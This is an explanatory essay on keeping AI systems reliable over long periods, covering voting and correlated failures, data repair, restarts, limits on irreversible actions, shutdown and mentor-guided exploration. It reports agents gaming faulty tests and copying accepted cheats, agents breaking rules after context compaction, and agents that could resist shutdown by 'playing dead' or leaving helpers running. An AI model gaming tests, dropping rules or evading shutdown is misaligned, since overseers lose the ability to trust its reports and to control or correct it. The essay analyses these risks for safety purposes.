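Agents that start out independent can stop being independent once they see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, where agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

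At these rates, a majority vote would barely reduce the risk of cheating. If three agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, a majority would cheat about 1.4% of the time. But if two of them first saw the third's accepted work and then cheated at the rates Vaid found, a majority would cheat about 7% of the time, as often as a single agent working alone.

The cheats spread even when an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest agents worked better when the record had not marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

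The effect depends heavily on the model. In 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it never cheated and always reported the faulty test. The results do not show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board, but notes that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

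### Making the voters more independent

Using different models helps more than varying the prompt style. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, groups of five programs from more than one model achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Varying the prompt style raised the figure only from 42% to 44%. But a weaker model can cancel the benefit of combining models. The best pair solved 97% of problems by voting, while the stronger of the two solved 98% alone.

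Models from different companies may also share much of their training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible source of dependence. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same agent software failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written with different agent software. Separately trained models are therefore worth trying, but the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently.

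Another remedy, which works only where stopping is safe, is to stop the system when its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. If two independent programs are each wrong on 1% of steps, both are wrong on only one step in 10,000, but the system stops on about 2% of steps.

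Voters also need different information, because a flaw in shared instructions can mislead all of them. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project whose engineers wrote two independent specifications and checked mathematically that the specifications agreed before anyone wrote the programs. For language models, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote. Pushkin and Abbé had a model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and pooled the predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle in every run. But their system looks ahead only when the first votes disagree, so it doesn't catch unanimous mistakes.

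Vaid's results suggest a simpler precaution, which is to have agents vote before they see each other's work. MAKER does this, since each vote on a move comes from a separate call to the model.

### Testing for independence

Testers can check whether such measures work by running all the voters on the same inputs and recording which ones fail on each. Knight and Leveson's method uses the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more voters would fail together by chance, then compares that with the observed number. Nogueira and colleagues' share of the possible gain shows how much benefit is lost to the remaining dependence. They also tested unusual inputs separately and found that failures coincided even more on those, so an average over ordinary cases can make voters look more independent than they are. For agents that will work in teams, Vaid recommends tests in which they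 can see one another's graded work.

Testers also need a reliable source of correct answers. Knight and Leveson used a 28th program as their standard and acknowledged that they would have missed any fault common to all 28.

Even a good test cannot easily confirm that common-cause failures are very rare, because the rule of three applies to joint failures too. Multiplying the voters' separate failure rates would give a very low figure after far fewer trials, but it assumes that the voters fail independently, which is what the test was meant to establish.

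## Repairing damage before it accumulates

When AI systems vote on a decision, every step starts with fresh votes. But damage to a copy of stored data stays until somebody repairs it, as does damage to an agent's memory or to any program that runs for months. Without repair, even a large stock of spare copies eventually runs out.

### Why spare copies run out

Suppose an operator keeps three copies of a file and checks them periodically, replacing any copy that disagrees with the majority. In each step, meaning the interval between two checks, each copy has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of going bad. Good copies stop being the majority only if at least two go bad in the same step. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that both copies in a given pair go bad is (1/10,000)², so the risk per step is about 3 in 100 million.

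With seven copies, at least four must go bad in the same step. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so the risk is about 35 × (1/10,000)⁴, or 3.5 in 10^15.

These low figures depend on the repairs. The table shows the chance of having lost the majority after 10,000 steps, or about 27 years of daily checks.

| Copies | No repairs | Repairs at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 0.03% |
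| 7 | 77% | 0.0000000035% |

Without repairs, seven copies do worse than three. By that time each copy has a 63% chance of being bad, so a larger group is more likely to have a bad majority.

An operator who also keeps a reliable checksum, a short number calculated from the original data, can recognise a good copy even when the other two have gone bad. The data is then lost only if all three copies go bad in the same step, which has a probability of one in a trillion.

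Many faults in real archives stay hidden until somebody looks for them. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, use a rough model of two disks holding the same data. Each disk develops a hidden fault, such as an unreadable sector, about once in 32 years. If nobody checks the disks, the model gives a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking them three times a year cuts this to 0.8%. If one fault makes a second ten times as likely, perhaps because the disks share a power supply, the chance rises to 7.8% even with these checks.

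### A fixed design still fails in the end

Seven copies with daily checks would last about 780 billion years on average. But the risk per step is still constant, so to have a chance of never losing the data, the operator has to keep adding copies or keep shortening the time between checks.

Adding copies is the more efficient way to reduce the risk per step. In this example, each extra pair of copies cuts that risk by a factor of at least 2,500. Suppose the operator starts with three copies and adds two more each time the system's age, counted in steps, reaches another power of a thousand. Each period between additions is about a thousand times as long as the one before, but its total risk is less than half as large because the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the length grows. The total risk over all time is about 0.005%. At its trillionth step, the system has only nine copies.

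Checking more often helps less. With three copies, halving the interval between checks quarters the risk per interval but doubles the number of intervals, so the daily risk only halves. To make the sum of the daily risks finite, the number of checks per day would have to grow faster than the system's age. With seven copies, halving the interval cuts the daily risk eightfold, so the number needs to grow only slightly faster than the cube root of the age. In both cases, checks eventually become so frequent that mistakes made during checking could outweigh the faults that checking finds.

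Both schedules rely on copies failing independently. If a single event can destroy all the copies at once, the risk can't fall below the probability of that event. The same limit applies to voting.

### Preserving an AI system's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that error correction could preserve an AI system's goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A society with AGI could store its goals as whole AI minds. People could later restart a stored mind and ask it about a new dilemma, which they can't do with the writers of the Bible.

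They first argue that the stored information need not decay. The computer can run each part of a calculation on several pieces of hardware and put the results to a vote. As with MAKER's votes, the redundancy needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

This relies on two assumptions. The first is that the system stores its information as discrete numbers, as almost all AI systems do. A majority vote can restore a flipped bit exactly, whereas averaging several slightly wrong voltages gives another slightly wrong voltage. The second is that errors are independent. That is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the computer, so the institution would also need copies at distant sites.

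In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and that the computer resets every bit once a day to the value most of its copies hold. With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct for the full billion years. Three copies would leave over a million errors in the petabyte, but five would give a 99.99% chance of no errors. To protect the data from accidents such as earthquakes, Finnveden added backups at five sites, assuming that each site has a 0.1% daily chance of destruction and is replaced within a day. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

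This is also a fixed design. Over a trillion years, its chance of losing data would be about 37%. Using seven copies of each bit and six sites would cut that to about 0.04%, but would need 42 times the original storage.

Archivists are less confident. *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies* calls affordable, reliable preservation at large scale an unsolved problem. The difference is partly in how much data has to survive. In reply to worries about cost, Finnveden said that an institution might need this much protection for only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

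Finnveden and his co-authors think the argument about preserving information is solid. They also think an institution with overwhelming military and economic power could defend itself against most threats, with exceptions for alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and unforeseen physical events on the scale of the universe. They are unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. They are less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored goals, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

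### Intact goals can still be misread

Perfectly preserved data is useless if nobody can interpret it. Baker and colleagues describe a company that closed a research laboratory and sent its projects on tape to another laboratory. By the time researchers wanted the data, nobody knew what was on which tape, and there was too much data to index again.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. An AI system acting in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its goals, or the meaning of the concepts that define them, without any computing error. Copies that learned the same things would change in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

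Their main remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a difficult question arises, and tell it only what it needs to know. The institution could give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders to check whether the order affects their answers. Copies that had learned less could also supervise those that had learned more. In the extreme case, an institution could halt progress in philosophy to avoid troublesome arguments, though Finnveden and his co-authors hope that few would.

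One reader objected that all the copies might share a flaw in their reasoning. A bad argument that exploited the flaw could then persuade every fresh copy to pursue something other than the original goal. Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open problem for any civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. This redundancy helps only if some reviewers don't share the flaw.

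The stored goal may also have been wrong from the start, in which case error correction would preserve the mistake. If there is a 10% chance that the designers specified the goal badly, no amount of copying can raise the chance of a good result above 90%. Finnveden and his co-authors warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They suggest that an institution might resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could then correct a mistake, but the goals would no longer be fixed.

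### Restarting from a clean state

Running programs accumulate damage too, such as rounding errors and memory that they fail to release. Engineers call this software ageing. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) cites studies that found it in databases, Android phones and object-detection systems, as well as early evidence of it in applications written by language models.

The usual remedy is software rejuvenation, which means shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, *Software rejuvenation*, 1995). Rejuvenation is meant to prevent failures, whereas checkpointing regularly saves a program's state so that it can resume from there after a failure (Garg, Huang and colleagues, *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*). The two work well together, but resuming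 from a checkpoint saved after unnoticed damage will bring the damage back.

Now let a step be one action, and suppose the risk starts at b just after a restart and rises by c with every step. If the operator restarts the system every R steps, the average risk per step is about

b + cR/2

Halving the restart interval halves the part of the risk that comes from ageing, but doesn't change b. If b is above zero, restarts alone can't make the total risk finite, however frequent they are.

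Restarts can also do harm, for example by interrupting a delicate operation. If each restart causes a permanent failure with probability r, restarting adds r/R to the average risk per step, and the best interval between restarts is √(2r/c). In the following invented example, b is one in a million and c is one in a billion.

| Steps between restarts | Average failures per million steps, harmless restarts | Average failures per million steps, one restart in 2,000 fatal |
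|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 6.05 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 6.05 |

If one restart in 2,000 is fatal, restarting every 100 steps is as dangerous as restarting every 10,000. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* derives restart schedules that minimise expected cost in more realistic models.

All this assumes that the risk rises between restarts. If the risk is highest just after a restart, as some of the curves fitted to METR's data suggest, frequent restarts increase the total risk.

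One kind of change in AI agents seems to appear early and then persist. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents and tested how models answered unrelated questions at various points. For instance, a model might say in a fresh chat that it had no preferences, but name a favourite programming language partway through a long session. In the session used to compare 23 models, 17 clearly shifted away from their usual manner. The shift was often present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily. If the shift appears this early, a restarted agent would soon change again. A single short exchange restating the intended behaviour restored nearly all the models tested, without a restart. But the study measured the models' manner of answering, and the risk of serious harm might follow a different pattern.

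### What an agent loses in a restart

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent solved this, but the new agent relied on its predecessor's notes to know what had been done, and the resets added cost, delay and complexity. The next model Anthropic tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer had the problem, and the company's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

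The notes can leave out a safety rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested a related procedure called compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of an agent's history. Each test began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request to do something the rule forbade. Seven models never broke the rule while it was in their context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation and by 6 points for general safety rules, which models often follow without being told.

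Omitting the rule from the summary seems to cause the violations. With one model, violations occurred in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Chen's remedy is to reinsert the rules automatically after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens. No violations occurred in the 189 runs with this protection. If the runs were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on the risk per run.

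Anthropic's newer system keeps a full log of each session outside the agent, so if the agent crashes, a replacement can read the log and continue. This preserves information but makes the restart less clean, because the log still contains any misleading text that caused trouble the first time.

### What a restart cannot undo

Restoring an agent's memory does not reverse a payment or recover a deleted message. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) therefore proposes a recovery procedure that works backwards through the agent's actions to find where the agent went off course, then lists the changes the agent made to outside systems after that point. Someone can then try to reverse those changes where possible.

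A restart can even repeat the harm. If an agent makes a payment, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it may pay again because it has no memory of having paid. Ordinary software has safeguards against this, but the receiving system can recognise a duplicate only if the restarted program sends exactly the same request. *ACRFence* (2026) found that language-model agents issue different requests after a restart, which get past these safeguards. It proposes using a small language model to compare the meaning of each new irreversible request with those on record.

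*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent restored to an earlier state could grant a permission that somebody has since revoked. It recommends recording every irreversible action and its result, then reusing that result after a restart instead of repeating the action. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 provide any way to roll an agent back.

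## Limiting exposure to dangerous steps

Here a step is one action, and a failure is permanent harm. A system with a constant risk per step can still have a good chance of never failing if it stops running soon enough. Retiring a system leaves the risk of each action unchanged but limits the number of actions that can go wrong. Removing a system's power to do irreversible things has a similar effect.

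### The chance of failing before retirement

Suppose each action has a probability p of causing permanent harm, and after each harmless action the operator retires the system with probability r. Let F be the probability that the system ever fails. It may fail on its first action, with probability p. If it doesn't, and the operator keeps it running, it is back where it started. Therefore

F = p + (1 − p)(1 − r)F

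and solving for F gives

F = p ÷ (p + r − pr) ≈ p ÷ (p + r)

when p and r are both small. Every run ends in either failure or retirement, and the odds between them are about p to r. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, retirement must be about 99 times as likely as failure at each step.

The table shows results for a risk of one in ten million per action. In the middle column, the operator retires the system at random, with the average life shown. In the last column, the operator retires it after exactly that many actions.

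| Actions before retirement | Chance of failure, random retirement | Chance of failure, fixed life |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.99% | 0.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 63% |
| No retirement | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that retirement stays equally likely as the system ages, but operators may be reluctant to retire a system that has worked well for years. Suppose the chance of retirement at step t is 1/(t+1)². Then half of all systems would never be retired, even if nothing went wrong. With a constant risk p per step, each of those would eventually fail, so the overall chance of failure would be at least one half, however small p is.

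### A line of successors

A system that takes 100,000 actions, each with a one in ten million risk of failure, has about a 1% chance of failing. If a hundred such systems serve one after another, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Together they take ten million actions, so the risk is the same as if a single system took them all. Retiring one system and replacing it with another therefore does not limit the total risk from the series.

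This calculation assumes that each system's risk is independent of the others'. If all hundred systems instead share a design, and the 1% is the probability that this design has a fatal flaw, the total risk could stay close to 1%.

An endless line of AI systems has a chance of never failing only if the systems' risks of failure add up to a finite number. This would happen, for example, if each system were half as likely to fail as the one before it.

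The line of systems can also end. If each system has a 1% chance of failing and a 10% chance of having no successor, the retirement formula gives about a 9% chance that the line ever fails.

### When exposure grows as fast as safety improves

If the risk per action halves every year while the number of actions doubles, the yearly risk doesn't fall. Suppose a fleet of agents takes a million actions in its first year, each with a one-in-100-million risk of failure, for a total of 1%. Ten years later each action is about a thousand times safer, but the fleet takes about a thousand times as many, so the yearly risk is still 1%. Over a century the chance of failure is about 63%. The risk of the nth action falls roughly as 1/n, which is just too slow for the sum of the risks to stay finite.

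If the number of actions grew by only 50% a year, the yearly risk would fall by a quarter each year and add up to 4% over all time. If the number of actions tripled every year, the yearly risk would rise by half each year, and the chance of failure within ten years would be about two thirds.

The use of coding agents has grown quickly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, had doubled since January. If the number of actions grew at the same rate, the risk per action would have had to halve in about six weeks to keep the total risk steady. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the share of software projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

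The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it later fell somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

### Comparing practical limits

Operators can limit exposure by capping the length of a run, letting permissions expire, replacing irreversible actions with reversible ones, or requiring a person to approve the irreversible ones. To compare these limits, suppose a hypothetical agent takes a million actions a year, of which 0.8%, or 8,000, are irreversible, the same share as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. Suppose also that each irreversible action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing permanent harm and that the other actions are harmless.

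| Limit | Chance of permanent harm in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Runs of at most 1,000 actions, with immediate restarts | 7.7% |
| Permission for irreversible actions expires after 30 days, but the operator always renews it | 7.7% |
| Half of the irreversible actions replaced by reversible ones | 3.9% |
| A person reviews irreversible actions and stops 90% of the harmful ones | 0.8% |
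| Permission for irreversible actions expires after 30 days, with no renewal | 0.7% |

Only the permission that expires permanently keeps the total risk finite over an unlimited future. Human review lowers the risk tenfold, but the risk stays constant, so after ten years it adds up to the same 7.7% that the unrestricted agent faces in one year. Short runs don't help in this example because the number of irreversible actions stays the same. If errors build up during a run, though, short runs can reduce the risk of each action because each new run starts without those errors.

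Claude Code's scheduled tasks show how easily a user can follow one time-limited task with another. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* explains that users can have Claude Code repeat a task at set intervals, for example to check on a long-running job. When the feature appeared in March 2026, each recurring task deleted itself after three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. A later copy of the documentation on jc-aiwiki gives a limit of seven days, which raises the number of times an hourly task runs from about 72 to about 168. A user who wants more runs can recreate the task before it expires. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks that run on its own servers and continue after a restart, even when the user's computer is off.

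Human approval is much more practical if it covers only irreversible actions. The hypothetical agent takes about 2,700 actions a day, of which about 22 are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. New Claude Code users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

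Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they watch it work and step in when necessary. That may be sensible when mistakes can be repaired. But an interruption can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand, either by a person or by a program like the one in STAR-Guard.

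### Regulating the length of autonomous runs

Some AI laws use the amount of training computation as a sign of danger. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) objects that agents now gain much of their ability from reasoning while they run, which a limit on training does not capture. Osogami proposes regulating how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry a very low risk of catastrophe.

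Developers would have to tell a regulator which actions the agent may take, how long it may act alone, and what evidence shows that shorter runs are safe. The limit on acting alone could apply only to actions with tangible outside effects, such as operating a machine. For agents that work together, the limit would apply to all their connected actions combined. Osogami has no solution yet for agents that collaborate by chance.

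Whether such a limit reduces the total risk depends on where the danger comes from. Osogami's main concern is that thousands or millions of individually harmless actions could add up to a catastrophe. If a harmful plan needs at least 1,000 actions, a limit of 500 per run prevents it, however many runs there are, as long as the agent cannot continue the plan from one run to the next. But if each action carries its own small risk, dividing a million actions into 2,000 runs of 500 leaves the total risk the same.

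The evidence would also be hard to collect. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a run has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe takes three million runs without one. Even then, those runs would provide no evidence about an agent that behaved well for T − 1 actions and caused harm on the next. Osogami raises a similar worry about agents that act harmlessly until a chosen date. Osogami offers the proposal as a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of AI autonomy.

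### Why a random chance of shutdown is not enough

An agent that is certain to shut down eventually can still be very dangerous. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one, in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. One of their definitions counts an agent as safe if it reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. They point out that any agent can be made to meet this definition by giving it a 1/N chance of shutting down at every step, and that this would not be an adequate solution to AI safety.

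By the retirement formula, if the chance of shutdown is one in a million per step, an agent with a one-in-ten-million risk of permanent harm per step has a 9% chance of causing that harm before it is shut down. With a one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance is 99.9%. Agents that don't fail would run for a million steps on average, but 37% would run for longer than that and 5% for more than three million steps.

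Random shutdown is also wasteful, because it stops safe runs as often as dangerous ones. To cut the 9% risk to about 1%, the operator would have to make the average run ten times shorter. A monitor that stopped 90% of harmful actions in time would reduce the risk by about as much without shortening the safe runs.

The formula also assumes that the agent really stops. Gunter and colleagues define shutdown in a way that allows an agent to resist for a while, as long as it shuts down later. They also describe agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which they can return. They prove that an agent that shuts down promptly will still do so after small enough changes in the environment, provided that no such lookalike state exists. An agent might also leave copies or helpers running elsewhere. The definition of shutdown can exclude this, but Gunter and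 colleagues acknowledge that such helpers may be hard to identify in practice. If there is a 1% chance that the agent is of a kind that can evade shutdown, and its risk per step stays constant, the chance of eventual failure is at least 1%, however often the operator tries to shut it down.

### Agents that must try everything

Some agents expose themselves to danger because they learn by trial and error. A reinforcement learning agent tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, proves that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated if it is guaranteed to become optimal in every environment.

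The guarantee is fairly weak because it only requires the agent to eventually do as well as any agent could from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if no action can improve its situation. Yet the agent must keep taking risks to meet even this guarantee.

Suppose an agent has tried a dangerous plan nine times and intends never to try it again. Its experience is consistent with a world in which a tenth attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. In that world, never trying again would be a permanent mistake. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every world must therefore make the tenth attempt, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

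This result holds even if the attempts become extremely rare. An agent that tries the plan only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on spends a vanishing share of its time exploring, but it still makes infinitely many dangerous attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, it has about an 88% chance of being destroyed within 20 attempts.

The proof relies on three main assumptions:

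- The guarantee covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time.
- In the real environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The paper calls this the "No Heaven" assumption. All the existing agents with this guarantee meet the same fate even without it.
- The agent keeps encountering recognisable situations in which some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying it. If these situations stop occurring, the agent counts as "incapacitated".

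A slightly weaker version holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time, provided the dangerous opportunities keep making up a positive share of their steps.

An agent can avoid this fate by accepting that it may miss something better. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable model of the world by its probability, may eventually stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with a simpler agent that chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and an experimental one. There is a 50% chance that the experimental action never gives any reward, a 25% chance that it gives 1 from the start, and a 25% chance that it starts giving 1 at some unknown later time. Experimenting immediately is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries the experimental action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance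 that it never gives any reward rises to about 99%, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

Sometimes trial and error cannot work. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two possible actions. One gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a permanent trap that gives no reward. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can do well in both versions of the world, so information about the danger has to come from outside.

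In Kosoy's method, it comes from the advisor to whom the agent delegates some decisions. The advisor must avoid traps and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in any situation. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and drops those that become too improbable. It acts on its own only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might have taken the same action, and otherwise it delegates. If the true hypothesis is still on the list, such an action can't be a trap. The agent can also outperform the advisor by regularly choosing the best actions that the advisor takes only occasionally.

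Kosoy proves limits on how much reward the agent loses and how many times it delegates. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on lost reward, as a share of the maximum, falls tenfold, and the limit on delegations rises about tenfold. The proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, situations and actions, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm in advance to how far ahead the agent will plan.

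In the replies to *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy describes a generalisation that allows the advisor a small chance of causing lasting damage. This matters because people may want an AI system to do things that the advisor can't do alone, such as stopping a dangerous AI system.

To avoid reckless exploration, Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which also lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking tends to zero. They compare this with a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions, which interferes less with the agent but requires the mentor to recognise the danger. A person may never take some complicated and disastrous series of actions because they would never think of it, yet fail to recognise the danger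 if an agent proposed it. Human approval of irreversible actions has the same weakness.

### Avoiding what has never happened before

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that avoids disasters its designers cannot define. The agent keeps a large set of models of the world, each with a probability. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks a mentor to act instead if every plan might earn nothing or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

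This works because one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until some unprecedented event, such as a particular kind of disaster, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until that event happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep taking this model into account, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or ask the mentor.

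Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) ÷ w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the model that predicts zero reward after the event. This limit covers the agent's whole life, however long. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1% requires β to be 99.999999%. Letting the mentor choose the actions for an initial period could raise w, so the agent would need less extreme pessimism.

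The agent does more than copy its mentor. In one example, heads earns more than tails, but the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The design is a mathematical ideal and would be impractical to compute for any complex set of models. Its guarantee requires the set to include both the true world and the model that predicts zero reward after the event. The guarantee doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes.

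### How often the agent has to ask

An agent can ask questions less and less often and still ask infinitely many. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's chance of asking tends to zero, but this leaves open whether it ever stops asking. If the chance at step t is 1/t, the agent asks about 14 questions on average in its first million steps and never stops. If each answer has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, those 14 questions add only about 0.014% to the risk, but a disaster is certain if the agent runs forever.

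Plaut and colleagues give more precise limits on the number of questions and the extra risk of catastrophe for an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent measures how far the current situation is from earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action it now plans to take, and asks for help if none is close enough. The limits depend heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If one number is enough, making a run ten times as long multiplies the limit on questions by about 6.8 and roughly halves the limit on extra risk. With ten numbers, it multiplies the limit on questions by about 9.5 and lowers the limit on extra risk by only about 10%. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might do much better.

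*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with infinitely many situations and no resets. As the run gets longer, the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both tend to zero. But the total number of questions can still grow without limit, so the mentor's risk per answer would also have to fall fast enough for the sum of those risks to be finite.

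## Approving an endless series of changes on a fixed risk budget

Developers keep changing AI systems after release, and some systems now propose changes to themselves. Accepting a bad change can make every later action more dangerous. In this section, each proposed change is a step, and accepting a bad one is a failure.

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each change, and its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a bad change. By the summability theorem, a gate that receives an endless series of bad changes has a nonzero chance of rejecting them all only if its false acceptance rates over the series have a finite sum. A gate can meet this condition by rejecting everything, so the difficulty is meeting it while still accepting good changes.

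### Dividing the budget

The designer starts with a risk budget δ, the largest tolerable probability of ever accepting a bad change. If there will be exactly K changes, each can get an equal share, δ/K. With a budget of 5% and 100 changes, the gate can have a false acceptance rate of at most 0.05% per change.

Equal shares don't work when the number of changes is unknown, because any fixed share above zero eventually adds up to more than the budget. The designer can instead give the kth change a share of

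δ ÷ [k(k + 1)]

These shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel.

| Change | Share of a 5% budget, 100 changes planned | Share of a 5% budget, number unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 10th | 0.05% | 0.045% |
| 100th | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000th | nothing left | 0.000005% |

Under the second scheme, only the first nine changes get more than an equal share of the risk budget, and the hundredth gets about a hundredth of an equal share. A rejected change also uses up its share, because there was a risk that the gate would accept it.

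### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn from data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The results below come from the paper's September 2026 revision.

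Their gate compares each candidate with the current version on a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tasks solved. A change counts as bad unless it raises the expected score, so even a harmless change with no effect is bad in this sense. The procedure has five steps:

1. The system or its developers propose changes and may screen them with quick tests.
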